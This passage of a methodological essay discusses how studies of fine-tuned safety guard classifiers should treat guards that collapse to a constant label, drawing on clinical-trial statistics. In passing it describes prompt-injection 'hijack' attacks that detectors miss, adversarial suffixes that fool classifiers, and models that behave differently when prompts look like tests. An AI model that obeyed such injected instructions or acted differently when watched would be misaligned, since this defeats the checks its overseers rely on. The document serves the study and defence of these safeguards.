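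Like the paired scores for vulnerable code, PSS has the weakness that a coin toss scores 25% on average. All six specialised guards that Song and colleagues tested scored below that, at 10.5% or less, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 18.8%. Subtracting the reversed pairs, as Cichoń and Dmitruk do for code, would correct for guessing.

When PSS is used to judge an adaptation, its level matters more than its change, because a guard whose output stays constant scores 0 both before and after. Among working guards, though, the change can show a decline that isn't visible in F1. Song and colleagues shuffled the order and names of the policies during fine-tuning, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average F1 by 7.2 points but lowered its PSS on unfamiliar policies by 9.7.

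The method suits only guards that take a policy as part of their input, as Llama Guard does for text. A good guard with a fixed policy would score zero. The method also needs reliable labels for every combination of policy and item. Song and colleagues had three models record facts about each image, such as whether it shows alcohol, and used fixed rules to derive the labels from those facts. People who judged the items without seeing the labels agreed with 88–90% of them.

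### Checking a comparison of adaptation methods

Constant output can also distort a comparison between two methods of adaptation. If a guard gives every input the same label after either method, the two methods' scores are identical in every run, and the methods will pass a statistical test for equivalence.

Alderete and colleagues tested whether LoRA and full fine-tuning were equivalent, so their results are worth checking for constant output. They trained a matched pair of 400-million-parameter models to label prompts safe or unsafe. One was an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, and the other was a decoder, which reads from left to right. On the encoder, full fine-tuning led by 2.06 points of balanced accuracy at learning rates taken from earlier work. After they tuned both learning rates in the same way, LoRA led by 0.37 points, with a 90% interval from 0.00 to 0.75. This interval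 was well within the 2-point margin they had set in advance, so they called the methods equivalent.

The two methods scored 84.45% and 84.07%, and a constant classifier would score 50%, so the agreement is between working classifiers. None of the eight trained cells in the main experiment averaged below 78.0%. An average can hide a collapsed run, but the spread limits how bad any single run can have been. If $n$ runs have a standard deviation of $s$, none of them can be further from the mean than

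$$\frac{s(n-1)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

In the weakest cell, with 15 runs and a standard deviation of 1.8 points, a run can be at most 6.5 points below the mean, so no run scored below about 71%. The same calculation rules out constant-output runs in the other cells.

One or more of the study's LoRA runs may have collapsed to a constant label. At five times the original learning rate, LoRA averaged 68.0% on the validation data over five runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points, so a run could have scored as low as 47%. Full fine-tuning at five times its own rate averaged 83.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If some LoRA runs did collapse, the 68.0% mean describes neither them nor the runs that worked, and the number of collapsed runs would be more useful.

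In another comparison, putting the test prompts into capital letters lowered the score of the fully fine-tuned decoder with a classification head from 80.8% to 57.6%, and that of the LoRA version from 78.0% to 60.5%. Full fine-tuning went from leading by 2.8 points to trailing by 2.9. Both classifiers had lost most of their advantage over a constant answer on the capitalised prompts, so the reversal is weak evidence about which method trains the better guard.

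## The case for excluding constant-output results

A study can measure how well guards keep an ability through adaptation only if they had it beforehand. If a guard labelled every prompt unsafe before fine-tuning, it had no ability to lose, so an unchanged score afterwards is no evidence that the method preserves ability. The cell's score is just the floor, and averaging it with the scores of working guards, or ranking it against them, mixes a floor value with measurements of ability.

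Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, calculate how much a model has to lose. They study what language models forget during later training, using multiple-choice questions with $k$ options, and assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. If its accuracy before training is $a$, the share of answers it really knew, and therefore the most it can forget, is

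$$\max\left(\frac{ka-1}{k-1},\ 0\right).$$

At chance, where $a = 1/k$, this is zero.

Guessing evenly between labels is a poor description of a guard that always gives the same one. With two labels the formula becomes $2a-1$, so on a benchmark that is 60% unsafe, it would imply that an always-unsafe guard gets 20% of the answers right without guessing. Using balanced accuracy for $a$ fixes this. The most a guard can lose is then recall plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.78 for the working guard in the earlier examples and zero for a guard that always gives the same label, whichever label it gives and whatever the base rate.

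*Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B Capability, Effective Bit Budget, Storage Compression, and Deployment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to retention by subtracting the floor from both scores. This measure is undefined for a model that started exactly at the floor, so using it already excludes that model's result.

This argument applies only to the ability that the comparison measures. A guard that gives every input the same label at its current threshold can still have an AUROC of 0.95. Its labels already fail to distinguish inputs, so they can't get worse at it, but its ranking of inputs could still get much worse. It therefore belongs in a comparison of rankings.

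### Averages, ties and ranks

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes ten guard models, and four of them answer "unsafe" to every input both before and after fine-tuning. The other six lose an average of 8 points of balanced accuracy and these four lose none, so the mean loss over all ten is 4.8 points. If a share $c$ of the guards is constant both times, the mean change over all guards is $1-c$ times the mean change over the rest.

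If the researcher tries two methods on the same ten guards, both means shrink by the same factor, so the methods keep their order but the gap between them narrows. A difference of 3 points among the working guards becomes 1.8 points over all ten, which is within the 2-point margin that Alderete and colleagues set for calling two methods equivalent.

Including constant guards can reverse the ranking of two methods when their results come from different papers. Suppose method A lowers the scores of working guards by 10 points and method B lowers them by 6. Constant guards lose nothing, so if they make up half of the guards in the first paper and none in the second, the reported average losses are 5 and 6, and A appears safer.

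Constant-output results also create ties in the ranking, because all guards that always answer "unsafe" get the same score on a given benchmark, which depends on the base rate. On R-Judge they would all have an F1 of 0.690 and rank above the five real models that Wang and colleagues found below that score.

### When the evaluation is at fault

If a bad template or parser causes the constant output, the guard may still be able to tell the classes apart. The table cell then describes the evaluation code, and publishing it as the guard's result is an error, whatever the comparison is for. The first remedy is to fix the template or parser.

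*When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) reports results for TinyLlama-1.1B, a small language model fine-tuned with LoRA to read security logs and name the type and severity of a threat. On 50 examples, its accuracy on threat type was 0% because a strict parser discarded every "Threat Type:" field. A more tolerant parser scored the same outputs at 76%. Accuracy on severity was 58% with both parsers, since the strict one could read that field. Excluding the 0% score would have avoided a false claim about the model, but it would also have discarded a usable result.

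Some faults can't be fixed by changing a setting. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard whose prompt puts the policy first and the text under review last. Truncation removes the text if it cuts from the right, or the policy that defines the verdict if it cuts from the left, so evaluators have to avoid it altogether. The paper also gives short scoring code and the result it should produce, a macro F1 of 0.813 on the Aegis 2.0 test set, so evaluators can confirm that their setup works before they run their own benchmark.

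Researchers who repair a parser should use it to rescore every model in the table, because the repair may raise other results too. If a guard's output is still constant after the repair, the argument from absent ability applies. If repair is impossible, for example because nobody saved the outputs, the researchers should remove the cell and say why.

### The dropped injection detector

Real exclusions are often harder to judge. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) measured how confident prompt-injection detectors are about the attacks they miss. For each detector, Biswas chose a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless standalone prompts, then applied the same threshold to other material, including 778 harmless documents and 150 "hijack" attacks. In a hijack attack, a document ends with an instruction that contains no harmful wording but changes what the AI does, such as telling it to translate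 its answer.

Biswas first trained a detector on the standalone prompts. It flagged nearly every document from outside that domain, harmless or not, and its AUROC was about 0.62. Biswas concluded that it was detecting the domain rather than injection, dropped it, and used three released detectors instead. Biswas later added a general model prompted to act as a judge.

| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Hijack attacks flagged | AUROC |
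|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by Biswas (dropped) | nearly all | nearly all | about 0.62 |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 39.7% | 30.7% | 0.424 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86M parameters | 14.5% | 30.7% | 0.625 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22M parameters | 2.7% | 3.3% | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.1% | 19.5% | 0.909 |

The first row is only roughly comparable with the others. It seems to predate a clean-up in which Biswas removed harmless instructions that had been counted as attacks.

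Near-constant labels can't justify the exclusion, because the study kept the smaller Prompt-Guard, whose labels were nearly as constant. It passed about 97% of the documents, while the dropped detector flagged almost all of them. Its AUROC was no better than the dropped detector's, yet the attacks it missed are among the study's main findings. The study also kept ProtectAI-v2, which flagged harmless documents more often than attacks.

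The argument that a detector lacked the ability to begin with doesn't justify excluding its result either. A detector trained on standalone prompts could presumably classify them, and the study set out to measure losses like its failure on documents.

Scope is a better reason for excluding the trained classifier. The study covers released detectors used as published, and Biswas trained this one for the study. Because it flags everything, it also misses too few attacks for the main metric, but that didn't require leaving it out. Biswas had already decided to report no confidence figure when there are fewer than ten misses. The larger Prompt-Guard missed only four jailbreaks, so the table leaves that figure blank and includes its others. The trained classifier could have been listed the same way.

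Excluding the trained detector also simplifies one of the paper's conclusions. Biswas reports that all the detectors miss most hijack attacks. The trained detector would have been an exception, but only because it flagged everything, which readers would have seen from its false-positive rate near 100%. Biswas discloses the exclusion and the reason for it, but the paper doesn't list it among the rules fixed in advance. Leaving the detector out of the main comparison was reasonable given the study's scope, but Biswas should still have reported its full results somewhere.

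### Broken answers counted as fair ones

The problem in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* is how to count unreadable output. The researchers asked language models which of two social groups had more of some trait. They labelled an answer unfair if the model picked a group and fair if it declined, then switched off small sets of attention heads to see whether the share of unfair answers fell.

One random set of heads produced the 34 broken answers described earlier. The labels for that condition show how much the results depend on the denominator. The fair counts are derived from the published rates.

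| Condition | Unfair | Fair | Unclassifiable | Unfair share of all answers | Unfair share of classified answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 98 | 2 | 0 | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Random heads switched off | 80 | 2 | 18 | 80.0% | 97.6% |

Counting unclassifiable answers as "not unfair" yields an improvement of 18 points, while leaving them out yields 0.4 points. The published results still list 19 answers in this condition as changing from unfair to fair, but only two of its answers were fair, so most of the 19 must be unclassifiable. Fourteen of the 19 were broken text, compared with 20 of the other 81 answers. With all the broken answers removed, the six conditions in this test differ no more than chance would produce ($p = 0.99$).

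The researchers exclude any condition in which more than 20% of the answers are unclassifiable. One condition had 18%, so it would have passed even though a third of its answers were broken. The labelling code had given an ordinary label to at least 16 of the 34 broken answers. A limit on unclassifiable answers therefore needs a separate check of the text.

The 20% rule did catch a more consequential case. The bias-removal method under study switches off selected heads, and one version of the selection for Llama-3.1-8B lowered the unfair share from 70.8% to 58.2%. It was the only selection tested that moved the result in the intended direction. But 25 of the 80 answers were unclassifiable, so the researchers excluded the condition and attributed the drop to the model breaking.

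Excluding the result was right. The 58.2% figure represents 32 unfair answers out of the 55 that could be classified. If all 25 unclassifiable answers were unfair, the share would be 71.3%, and if none were, it would be 40.0%. The unclassifiable answers could therefore account for the whole fall. But the counts aren't enough to call this "breakage". The check for broken text caught only one of the 80 answers, and the labelling code reads only the first 250 characters, so some of the 25 may be intact answers that reach their verdict later. Someone would have to read them to find out.

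The paper reports that the same limit removed one of the ten random sets of heads for Qwen and two of the ten for Llama, so readers can see that the rule wasn't made to exclude one awkward result.

### Fixing the rule in advance

One objection is that if several rules for excluding constant-output results are defensible, researchers can try each one and publish the results they prefer.

Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 models twice on 294 questions and found that ten defensible scoring rules put five different models in first place. Under the main rule, which counts an answer as correct only if it was right in both runs and treats unusable answers as wrong, Claude Opus 5 led with 245 correct (83.3%). Leaving out answers that hit the length limit put Qwen3.7 Plus first with 238 out of 280 (85.0%), although it had seven fewer correct answers. Leaving out unreadable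 answers put Gemini 3.7 Flash first with 244 out of 288. The leads were small, and 5.37% of the individual scores changed between two identical runs, so the top models may not differ, even though a leaderboard would have ranked one of them first.

Dropping individual answers is riskier than dropping a whole constant cell, because it can raise the score of the guard that failed. Dropping the cell can't improve that guard's result, but it does change the average and the list of guards compared, so the objection is still partly valid.

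The answer is to fix the rule before seeing any results. Lee fixed the scoring rules before running the 14 models, excluded only infrastructure failures (three of 8,232 results), counted unreadable answers as wrong, and published every variant. For a comparison of adapted guards, a suitable rule might be:

1. Test every guard's setup with a few obviously safe and unsafe prompts, and log the inputs. Repair any fault and rerun all the guards with the repaired code.
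2. Decide which guards qualify from their results before adaptation. Excluding guards for what happens afterwards would hide the ones that adaptation broke.
3. Require balanced accuracy to exceed 0.5 by two standard errors or, if the comparison uses rankings, require the same of AUROC. Any other floor should come from the benchmark's own label counts, since the fixed cutoff in Bayizere's automated check passed the worse of two models.
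4. Set a minimum coverage, such as the 90% that Wang and colleagues required on R-Judge, and check samples of the text for broken output.
5. Apply the rule to every guard, including the researchers' own. Publish the number excluded for each reason, their scores, and the average with and without them.

In the earlier example, the report would state that four of the ten guards were constant before adaptation and that the mean loss was 8.0 points over the other six and 4.8 over all ten. A reader who disagrees with the exclusion can use the 4.8-point figure. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* lists the excluded tasks' scores alongside its ten-task average, which gives readers a similar option.

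Counts are most useful when reported separately for each model. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI agents recognise risks while they work, lists each model's failed outputs, the number that reached the judges and the number excluded because the judges disagreed. Exclusions for disagreement were under 3% for every model, but failed outputs were concentrated in the smaller safety-tuned models, which a single total would have hidden. When the share of valid outputs is low, bounds on the scores also help. On InjecAgent, valid output ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models, so Wang and colleagues also calculated the scores twice, counting every invalid output first as safe and then as a successful attack.

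One weakness of the two-standard-error test is that its cutoff depends on the size of the benchmark. A guard with a balanced accuracy of 0.55 fails on 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, where the cutoff is about 0.57, but passes on 1,000 of each, where it is about 0.52. "Not shown to work" is therefore a more accurate label for an excluded guard than "constant", unless its outputs are identical. Guards that barely pass also do so partly by luck, so they will tend to score lower when retested after adaptation, even if adaptation has no effect. Researchers can avoid this bias by using half of the prompts to decide which guards qualify and the other half to measure the change.

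## The case for keeping constant-output results

The argument for keeping constant-output results is that they show what a guard's users would get. If an application receives 1,000 prompts and ten are unsafe, a guard that always answers "safe" lets all ten through, and one that always answers "unsafe" blocks the 990 harmless ones. Excluding such guards can also distort a comparison. If six guards have a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and four are constant, which gives them 0.5, the average for all ten guards is 0.71. A table with only the six overstates how well the guards perform as a group, and readers may assume that nobody tested the other four.

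This argument is stronger for guards that pass everything, because users have no reason to complain and the team may not notice the fault. If a guard blocks everything, the team that installs it will probably find out the same day, because nobody can use the application.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes a case where constant output depended on the user's settings. Leong asked general models to rate the risk of each prompt from 0 to 1, at first with a limit of 16 tokens per answer. Twelve of 31 models scored every input near 1.0, mostly because reasoning models spent the 16 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which Leong's parser turned into 1.0. In a further test on 100 prompts, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no valid scores with 16 tokens, but all three had an AUC of 1.000 with 500 tokens.

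A company that set a 16-token limit to save money would have a guard that blocks everything, or one that blocks nothing if its parser treats an empty answer as safe. Excluding the 16-token results would hide this failure and leave three classifiers that appear perfect. Leong has no data on how common such a low limit is. The results belong in a table if the row names the limit as well as the model.

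Dropping individual empty answers would be misleading too. Leong fitted a curve to the share of prompts for which o3 returned a valid score at a limit of $T$ tokens:

$$P(\text{valid}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(T-T_{50})}}.$$

For simple harmless prompts, $T_{50}$ was 46 tokens and $k$ was 0.173, compared with 117 tokens and 0.047 for harmful prompts with attack text appended. At a limit of 80 tokens, the curves predict valid scores for over 99% of the harmless prompts but only about 15% of the attacks, so dropping empty answers would exclude most of the attacks. The attacks also differed from the harmless prompts in length and content, so the higher $T_{50}$ may not be due to harmfulness.

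### When adaptation causes the collapse

In research on adaptation, a collapse is often the harm researchers are looking for. In one study, Granite Guardian stopped refusing harmful prompts after fine-tuning on harmless data. Excluding it because it no longer worked would have removed one of the study's main findings.

Dropping collapsed guards can also make the more harmful method look safer. Suppose researchers try two fine-tuning methods on ten guards, six sturdy and four fragile, all with a balanced accuracy of 0.85.

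| Method | Sturdy guards after | Fragile guards after | Mean loss, all ten | Mean loss, collapsed guards dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.50 (constant) | 15.2 points | 2.0 points |
| B | 0.84 | 0.68 | 7.4 points | 7.4 points |

The fragile guards lose more than the sturdy ones under either method. Method A makes their output constant, so the exclusion rule removes them from A's average. Method B only weakens them, so they stay in B's average. The rule therefore compares A's effect on six sturdy guards with B's effect on all ten, and A appears better by 5.4 points although B is better for every guard. This error arises because the rule selects guards by their results after adaptation, which the method under test influences.

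Dropping the four fragile guards from both averages restores the right order, with losses of 2.0 and 1.0 points. But it also shrinks the gap from 7.8 points to 1.0 and leaves out the fact that method A made four guards unusable.

Statisticians have the same problem in simulation studies, which compare statistical methods on artificial data. A method may fail to produce an estimate, or predict the same value for every case, which leaves some performance measures undefined. Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies*, reviewed 482 such studies and found that only 111 mentioned failures of any kind. Of the 81 studies whose handling of failures they could determine, 35 dropped failed results only for the method that failed, as in the last column of the table, and nine dropped the affected cases for every method.

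The way a study handles failed runs can affect research for decades. A 1996 simulation study supported the rule that a logistic regression needs ten events, such as deaths, for each variable in the model. Other researchers have cited it more than 8,000 times. According to Pawel and colleagues, later work showed that the 1996 study's findings came from how it handled runs in which the estimation failed.

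### The parallel with clinical trials

Clinical trials usually handle patients who stop treatment with intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps every patient in the group to which they were randomly assigned. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, warns that excluding patients who depart from their assigned treatment can bias the result, particularly if the frequency of departures and the reasons for them differ between groups. The equivalent for guards is to count every guard that the researchers adapted, including any that now give the same output for every input.

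Death is a harder problem because a dead patient has no quality of life to measure. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, describes a hypothetical drug trial that measures quality of life after two years.

| Share of patients | Score with the drug | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 900 | 700 |
| 40% | 600 | dead |
| 20% | dead | 800 |
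| 20% | dead | dead |

The drug raises survival from 40% to 60%, and raises the quality-of-life score by 200 points for patients who would survive either way. Yet survivors average 700 with the drug and 750 without it, which makes the drug seem to lower quality of life. These averages are misleading because they cover different groups of patients, just as the averages for methods A and B covered different guards.

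The FDA guidance *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) calls it inappropriate to summarise a life-saving treatment only by an average over survivors. One alternative it offers is to give patients who die a value that reflects their inability to function. Rubin objects to assigning death a number such as 0, because people differ in how they weigh death against a poor quality of life, and the result mixes facts with value judgements.

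Collapsed guards differ from patients who die during a clinical trial in several ways, some of which favour keeping the results. Under the FDA guidance, a trial cannot use the measured outcome regardless of death, because no outcome can be measured after a patient dies. A guard that collapses to a constant output still labels prompts, so researchers can score it regardless of the collapse. Unreadable output is closer to death, since there may be no verdict to score.

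Researchers can also copy a guard, apply each method to a separate copy, and see whether the guard avoids collapse under both. They may need several runs of each method, because collapse may vary between training runs. In Rubin's trial, each patient either gets the drug or doesn't, so Rubin never observes which of the four groups a patient belongs to.

The usual reason for intention-to-treat analysis doesn't apply here either. *Why intention-to-treat matters* explains that the approach protects the balance that random assignment creates between groups of patients. Researchers choose the guards for a benchmark, so there is no random assignment to protect. Excluding constant-output results instead makes the two averages cover different guards, and comparing the same guards under both methods fixes this.

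A guard that was constant before adaptation resembles a patient who turns out to have been ineligible for the trial. *Exclusion of enrolled participants in randomised controlled trials* gives reasons for and against dropping such patients. Dropping a guard that was already constant can't cause the bias in the example, because adaptation didn't affect its earlier output. The argument from selection bias therefore applies only to guards that become constant after adaptation.

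According to the FDA guidance, keeping patients who stopped treatment in an equivalence study can also make the two treatments look more alike than they are, because those patients may have similar outcomes in both groups. Guards that collapse under both methods have the same effect, so an equivalence study that keeps them should also report the comparison among the guards that still work.

### The shift-detection study

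Leong's main experiment shows how strongly a conclusion can depend on excluded cells. It tested a monitor that watches a safety classifier's scores and raises an alarm when their distribution changes. The monitor compares the latest $w$ scores with the first $w$ in the stream, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

$$D_w = \sup_x \left|\hat F_w(x) - \hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)\right|.$$

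Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts of one of five kinds: paraphrased harmful requests, requests in a mixture of languages, harmful requests inside long texts, real jailbreaks, and harmful requests with adversarial suffixes (strings that an algorithm has optimised to fool a classifier). Combining the five kinds with four classifiers, 20 random seeds and two values of $w$ gave 800 cells. The outcome was latency, the number of prompts between the start of the shift and the alarm.

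A cell was valid if the alarm came after the shift began and a matching stream of harmless prompts raised no alarm. By this rule, 694 cells were valid and 106 were not. Of the invalid cells, 68 had an alarm before the shift, 45 had an alarm on the harmless stream, and seven of these had both. Every shifted stream eventually raised an alarm, so the invalid cells all resulted from false alarms by the monitor. Leong doesn't attribute them to constant output from the classifiers.

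The invalid cells were most common with adversarial suffixes, at 23.8%, compared with 6.9–15.0% for the other shifts. Leong couldn't explain this, since a suffix can't set off an early alarm before it arrives.

Among the valid cells, the monitor's speed depended on the combination of classifier and shift. With DeBERTa, a small fine-tuned classifier, the monitor took an average of 28.4 prompts to detect paraphrases and 36.5 to detect suffixes, compared with 69.6 and 27.9 with Llama Guard 3. The classifier explained 24.8% of the variance in latency, and the type of shift explained 23.9%. Their interaction, or how much the differences between classifiers depend on the shift, explained another 18.6%.

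Leong then gave all 106 invalid cells the same long latency, trying the longest observed value, twice that value and the length of the stream. The interaction's share of the variance fell to 2–3%, and more than 90% of the variance was unexplained.

Most of this fall follows from the arithmetic. When the filled-in value is very large, the result depends on which cells were invalid and hardly at all on the real latencies. Given Leong's counts, the interaction would approach 1.5% and the unexplained share 94%, whatever latencies the monitor recorded in the valid cells. The method also assigns the longest delay to alarms that came too early. Leong rightly calls it a stress test and says that neither 18.6% nor 2–3% identifies the true interaction.

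A better check would add back 38 of the 106 excluded cells with their measured latencies. In those cells, the alarm on the shifted stream went off after the shift began, and Leong excluded them only because the alarm also went off on the harmless stream. The other 68 cells would still need an assumption.

The experiment has other limits. The shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts harmless, so the monitor may have detected harmful content instead of a change in wording. The software also cut every shifted text to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 long examples. The estimated interaction also fell from 25.8% to about 18.6% when Leong increased the number of seeds from five to 20.

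Another part of the study shows the value of keeping failed results. After an alarm, Leong used conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels meant to contain the correct one 90% of the time. To adapt it to the new inputs, the software gave more weight to calibration examples that resembled them. For three of the four classifiers, every example got the same minimum weight, so the adaptation did almost nothing. A table without these three would contain only DeBERTa, whose coverage (how often the set contained the correct label) rose by 39 points on paraphrases. Because Leong kept and investigated the failures, Leong also found a partial remedy. Reducing Llama Guard's internal representation to 32 dimensions raised its coverage on real jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5%.

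### How to score a kept result

The main objection to keeping constant guards is that raw scores can reward them, as the example of methods A and B shows. Suppose the benchmark has 300 unsafe and 200 safe prompts, each working guard has equal recall and specificity, and the four collapsed guards flag everything.

| Treatment of the collapsed guards | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped, balanced accuracy for the rest | 0.830 | 0.776 |
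| Kept, raw F1 | 0.813 | 0.805 |
| Kept, balanced accuracy | 0.698 | 0.776 |
| Kept as failures with a score of 0, balanced accuracy for the rest | 0.498 | 0.776 |

Raw F1 ranks the wrong method first because a guard that flags everything scores 0.750, while the fragile guards that still work under method B score only 0.718. If the collapsed guards had flagged nothing, method A's average F1 would be 0.513. The objection is therefore a good reason to avoid raw F1, but dropping the collapsed guards also ranks the wrong method first. Balanced accuracy allows them to stay in the comparison without rewarding them for flagging everything.

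*AMLB* (2022), a benchmark of systems that choose and train models automatically, similarly gives a system the score of a constant predictor when it crashes or runs out of time. These failures are related to dataset size and class imbalance, so ignoring them could raise a system's average by removing its harder tasks. The researchers considered using the score of a random forest, a stronger standard model, but decided this would be unfair to systems that hadn't failed. They describe the constant predictor's score as already a heavy penalty, and hope it will encourage developers to build more reliable systems.

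A score of 0 is harsher and harder to justify. A balanced accuracy of 0 means that every label is wrong, which isn't true of a constant guard. Scoring constant guards 0 also exaggerates small differences, since a nearly constant guard with a balanced accuracy of 0.51 keeps that score while a constant one drops from 0.5 to 0. Rubin's objection applies here, because the size of the penalty is a judgement about how bad a collapse is. Some users may want such a penalty, but researchers should state it and also show the result without it.

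Sometimes only a few training runs collapse. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) suggests filling in missing results with a weighted average of a method's mean score and the score of random prediction, where the weight depends on the share of failures. For balanced accuracy, if a share $q$ of the runs collapse and the others average $b$, this gives

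$$(1-q)\,b + 0.5\,q.$$

If three of 15 runs collapse and the rest average 0.84, the result is 0.772. The number of collapsed runs should appear beside it.

Any kept result also needs a label, because a balanced accuracy of 0.5 could come from a constant guard or one that guesses at random. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) shows the problem with unlabeled results in its audit of tools that rank the likely causes of faults in large software systems. After a change in a software dependency, one tool, CausalRCA, returned the columns of the input file in their original order in every case the researchers tested. There was no error message, and the leaderboard scored the order like any other ranking. On one dataset, CausalRCA beat another tool, CIRCA, by 0.184 because a duplicated column was lowering CIRCA's accuracy. After the researchers removed the duplicate, CIRCA led by 0.056,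 a difference small enough to be chance. A note that CausalRCA was returning the input order would have warned readers not to treat its score as evidence about the method.

Even with balanced accuracy, the average loss should cover only the guards that worked before adaptation. The other guards' scores can stay in the table, marked as constant. For method A, the full report would give a mean loss of 15.2 points over all ten guards, four collapses, and a mean loss of 2.0 points over the six that did not collapse. For method B, it would give a mean loss of 7.4 points over all ten guards, no collapses, and a mean loss of 1.0 point over the same six.

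## What decides between excluding and keeping

Most of the arguments for excluding constant-output results and for keeping them apply to different situations. Three questions determine which arguments apply:

- What should the comparison estimate?
- Is the evaluation or the model at fault?
- Was the guard constant before adaptation, or did it become constant afterwards?

Suppose researchers fine-tune four guards, A to D, and measure their balanced accuracy before and after. Guard C gives every prompt the same label both times, and guard D does so only after fine-tuning.

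| Guard | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.78 | −0.07 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.82 | 0.50 | −0.32 |

The researchers could report any of three averages, and each one answers a different question.

| Guards in the average | Mean change | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | −0.108 | How much did the whole set change? |
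| A, B and D | −0.143 | How much does fine-tuning cost a guard that works? |
| A and B | −0.055 | How much did the guards that still work lose? |

### What the comparison estimates

Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study aims to estimate its estimand. ECRIN, a European clinical research network, summarises what defines an estimand in a drug trial: the treatment, the population, the outcome variable, the summary measure, and a plan for events such as patients stopping treatment. The three averages above differ only in their population.

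A company about to fine-tune a working guard needs the mean that excludes C, −0.143, because C had no ability to lose. The company also needs to know that one of the other three guards collapsed, because none of them lost close to 0.143. A and B lost little, and D lost everything. With only three guards, the standard error of the mean is about 0.09.

The −0.108 figure is useful to a company that already runs all four guards and wants to know how an update affected them as a group. Such a company may care more about the guards' final scores than about how much they changed. After fine-tuning, the average balanced accuracy is 0.635, and only two of the four guards can tell safe prompts from unsafe ones.

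The −0.055 figure is useful to someone who has already fine-tuned a guard and confirmed that it still works, but it is a poor forecast for anyone else because nobody knows beforehand which guards will collapse.

Using it to compare methods would also bring back the selection bias in the earlier example of methods A and B. A gentler method that left guard D at 0.70 would keep D in the average and raise the reported loss from 0.055 to 0.077. A rule based only on each guard's state before fine-tuning avoids this, because guards A, B and D qualify under every method. Fleming (2025) raises a related concern about clinical trials whose main analyses use outcomes recorded after randomisation to handle events such as stopping medication.

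### Whether the evaluation or the model is at fault

If a fault in the evaluation caused the constant output, it should be fixed before deciding whether to exclude the classifier. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), which compares small classifiers with larger guards, includes a classifier whose logits were constant in 16-bit fp16 but which reached an F1 of 0.963 after a switch to bfloat16. Scoring code can matter as much as number formats. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that extracts a model's answers to maths problems, and the model's accuracy rose from 0.232 to 0.566, a larger effect than any Singh measured from compression.

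In the four-guard example, suppose someone saved the fine-tuned copy of D without its tokenizer, and the repaired copy scores 0.79. The mean loss for A, B and D then falls from 0.143 to 0.047. That repair changes the result more than switching between any two of the three averages does. If C was the faulty one instead, and it scores 0.83 and 0.79 after repair, it joins the average and the mean loss over all four guards is 0.118.

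Scores alone don't always show why a classifier failed. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* also reports that LlamaGuard-3-1B had a recall of 0 on all three of the paper's jailbreak test sets. A bad template may be the cause, since that model's accuracy depended on the template in Young's tests, but the zeros aren't enough to confirm it.

Running a second model through the same evaluation can help show whether the evaluation is at fault. Hossain and colleagues' keyword search found no refusals from Granite Guardian after ordinary fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned a copy on the same data with their protective penalty, and by the same search that copy refused 75% of the harmful prompts. The search can therefore recognise refusals from a fine-tuned Granite Guardian, which makes an evaluation fault less likely. A numerical error in the run without the penalty could still explain the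 lack of refusals.

If the cause remains unknown, the researchers can leave the result missing and calculate how much it could matter. Wang and colleagues had no usable AgentHarm result for the model Command-R, and they couldn't tell from their records whether the cause was the model's behaviour or a problem with the service that routed the requests. They left the result missing instead of scoring it as a failure. When they tried every combination of scores for the two models without AgentHarm results, the correlation with the separate jailbreak test stayed between 0.46 and 0.78. The same approach works for D. If fine-tuning didn't improve D, its true score afterwards lies between 0.50 and 0.82, so the mean loss for A, B and D lies between 0.037 and 0.143.

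### Whether the guard was constant before adaptation

Once the researchers have ruled out an evaluation fault, they decide whether to include the guard in an estimate of how much adaptation degrades performance based on the guard's state before adaptation.

| Before | After | Treatment in the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | Include |
| Working | Constant | Include at its measured score, and count it as a collapse |
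| Constant | Constant | Leave out, and show its scores |
| Constant | Working | Leave out, and report the gain separately |

If the method had repaired C, raising it from 0.50 to 0.75, the gain would be worth reporting, but it would not be evidence that the method preserves an existing ability. Including C in the average would make the mean change over the four guards −0.045, and C's improvement would hide most of D's collapse. A study of whether fine-tuning improves guards overall estimates a different quantity and should include C.

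### Marking robustness as not assessable

The table can still include C's scores, even though the average excludes them. C's robustness entry can be "not assessable", because a blank could mean that nobody tested C, and a change of 0.00 would look like the best result of the four.

*Acceptance Cards* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes a similar rule for a different kind of claim. Fine-tuning can leave a model behaving differently on prompts that look like tests than in ordinary use, and some training methods are meant to shrink that gap. The rule requires such a method to shrink the gap by more than chance would explain, shrink it on questions about new subjects too, change the model's weights in a way that matches the claimed mechanism, and work on a second task.

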